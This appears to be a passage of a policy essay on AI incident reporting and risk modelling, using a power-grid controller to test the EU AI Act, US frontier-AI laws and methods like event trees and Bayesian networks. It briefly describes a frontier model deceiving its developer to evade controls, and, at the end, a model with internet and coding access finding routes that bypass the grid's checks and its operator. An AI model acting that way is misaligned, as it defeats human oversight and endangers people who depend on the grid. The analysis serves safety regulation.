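Even after 2027, many narrow systems will be exempt. A grid controller already on the market when the high-risk rules start will fall under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Article 73 does not apply to AI in cars or aircraft, which have their own product laws. The July amendment added machinery to this group, which probably exempts many factory robots. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 requires providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

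The invented grid controller should count as a safety component, though its provider might also argue that it is not high-risk because it only improves efficiency. Under the July amendment, a system meant solely for "performance optimisation" or automation has no safety function, but the Act's definition of a safety component also includes any component whose failure endangers people or property.

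Article 72 may be a better basis for a precursor programme. It requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, including how they interact with other AI systems. The Commission has to publish a template for these monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. If the template required providers to record near misses, exposure and barrier failures by version, they would start to keep most of the records the programme needs. The records would stay with the provider unless an authority asked for them, so somebody would still have to collect and compare them.

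The two American laws address a different problem. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and the New York law takes effect in January 2027. Sidhu and colleagues explain that both use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as death or injury after a developer loses control of a frontier model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This category can include near misses, but not those involving an ordinary grid controller.

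A controller built on a frontier model is a harder case, because the model's developer might have to report an incident while the company that built the controller would not. But the developer might never learn of a dangerous command that the operator stopped.

Industry regulators already set stricter rules for some narrow systems. For example, NHTSA orders companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, but the order doesn't require them to report near misses or mileage either.

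### What a report should contain

In *AI Incidents* (2025), Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology propose a fuller report than these laws require. According to a summary by Sidhu and colleagues, it would record the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, who was affected, and the surrounding context. Reports would be mandatory for near misses and for incidents of any severity.

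Their proposal would provide the numerator of a rate. For the denominator, the regulator would need companies to report their exposure separately and regularly, because a form about one event cannot show how many commands the controller issued safely that year. The form should also have a line for each barrier, stating whether it worked, failed or was never needed. An analyst might work this out from the technical data, but with 1,000 reports a year it would be much easier if the company had to state it.

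Sidhu and colleagues note that a European Commission template has fields for a product's software and firmware versions, which would help analysts separate incidents by version. It also has fields for the start and end of an incident but doesn't define them. For a software fault, the end could mean when the harm stopped or when the company fixed the system. An analyst needs the date of the fix to work out how long a barrier was not working.

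More reports would mean more work for companies and regulators, and Wei and Heim did not compare the costs of reporting with its benefits. The burden should be smaller for a narrow system than for a general-purpose one. Wei and Heim point out that harms from general-purpose AI can occur in many industries, which scatters the relevant information among many organisations. A grid controller, by contrast, has one kind of customer and usually one regulator, which already knows the equipment.

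### Risk models for AI

Several groups have proposed ways to calculate the risk of AI systems. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews these proposals and reports on a workshop with 22 experts.

Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted probabilistic risk assessment to AI. Assessors using their method consider a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it can act on and which parts of society it could affect. They trace how each could lead to harm, then work backwards from the harms to check for missing paths. They give each risk a broad band instead of a single probability, and record their assumptions. The method would work well for drawing up the list of dangerous commands. But a band is too broad to show whether a shared forecast has raised a risk from 0.001 to 0.00275, so for a controller with years of data an analyst should use the counts.

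Murray and colleagues propose a method closer to the rate formula. They multiply how often an attack or accident begins by the chance that each later step succeeds, and then by the harm. Experts estimate how much an AI system changes each number, partly from the system's scores on standard tests. Some trials used language models in place of the experts. The work mainly concerns criminals who use AI for hacking, a subject with little direct data. For the grid controller, data from near misses and drills could replace many of the experts' guesses.

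An earlier proposal by Jackson and colleagues uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams whose arrows show how one event changes the probability of another. An analyst could draw arrows from "the forecast is wrong" to both "the controller issues a dangerous command" and "the operator misses it". This represents the shared cause directly, whereas most current models treat their inputs as independent. However, the number of probabilities needed grows quickly with the number of conditions. A barrier that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions needs 1,024.

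### Can anyone list the ways a narrow system fails?

Jackson and colleagues object to copying the nuclear method mainly because nobody can specify and bound the ways a frontier model fails, as engineers can for a reactor or a spacecraft. A frontier model has general-purpose abilities and works in open-ended surroundings. They add that the catastrophes being modelled have not happened and that near misses "are not well documented", so nobody can check a risk estimate against events. Workshop participants suggested that many current methods give only a lower bound on risk because they leave out scenarios nobody thought of.

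Records are just as poor for most narrow systems, but better reporting could solve this. The point about boundaries applies only in part, because the grid controller can only change the output of power stations and open or close switches. The number of combinations is still enormous, since 200 switches alone allow about $10^{60}$ settings, but the analyst can group them by result, such as an overloaded line.

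The analyst also does not need to know every cause, because the same protective equipment has to stop an overload whether it comes from a bad forecast, a software bug or a typing error. Across 50 grids with independent barriers, dangerous commands would reach that equipment about five times a year in total. Multiplying by the equipment's 1% failure rate gives 0.05 catastrophes a year across all the grids, or 0.001 for each.

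This shortcut fails if a cause also disables the last barrier. A hacker might change the settings of the protective equipment before sending a dangerous command, and a count of five ordinary overloads a year would not measure that risk. It also fails if nothing triggers the barrier. Two neighbouring controllers might each send commands that are safe by themselves but together make the system unstable. The calculated 0.001 is therefore also a lower bound, although analysts could raise it as they discovered new paths, as they have done for reactors.

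Driverless cars are harder to bound. A car can only steer, brake and accelerate, but it meets flooded roads, pedestrians thrown into its path and hand signals from police. Cars often have no equivalent of the grid's protective equipment, so an analyst cannot simply count how often the last barrier had to act. The workshop's objection is therefore stronger for a car than for a grid controller, even though both are narrow systems.

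Whether an analyst can use the event tree depends more on what a system can access than on whether its maker calls it narrow. If a general-purpose model runs the grid but can only choose from a fixed list of commands, which all pass through the same check, the analyst can still use the event tree. If the company later lets the model browse the internet and write its own programs, perhaps to get better weather data, the model may find ways to affect the grid that bypass the check and the operator. The analyst could then infer little about the risk from the number of commands those barriers caught.
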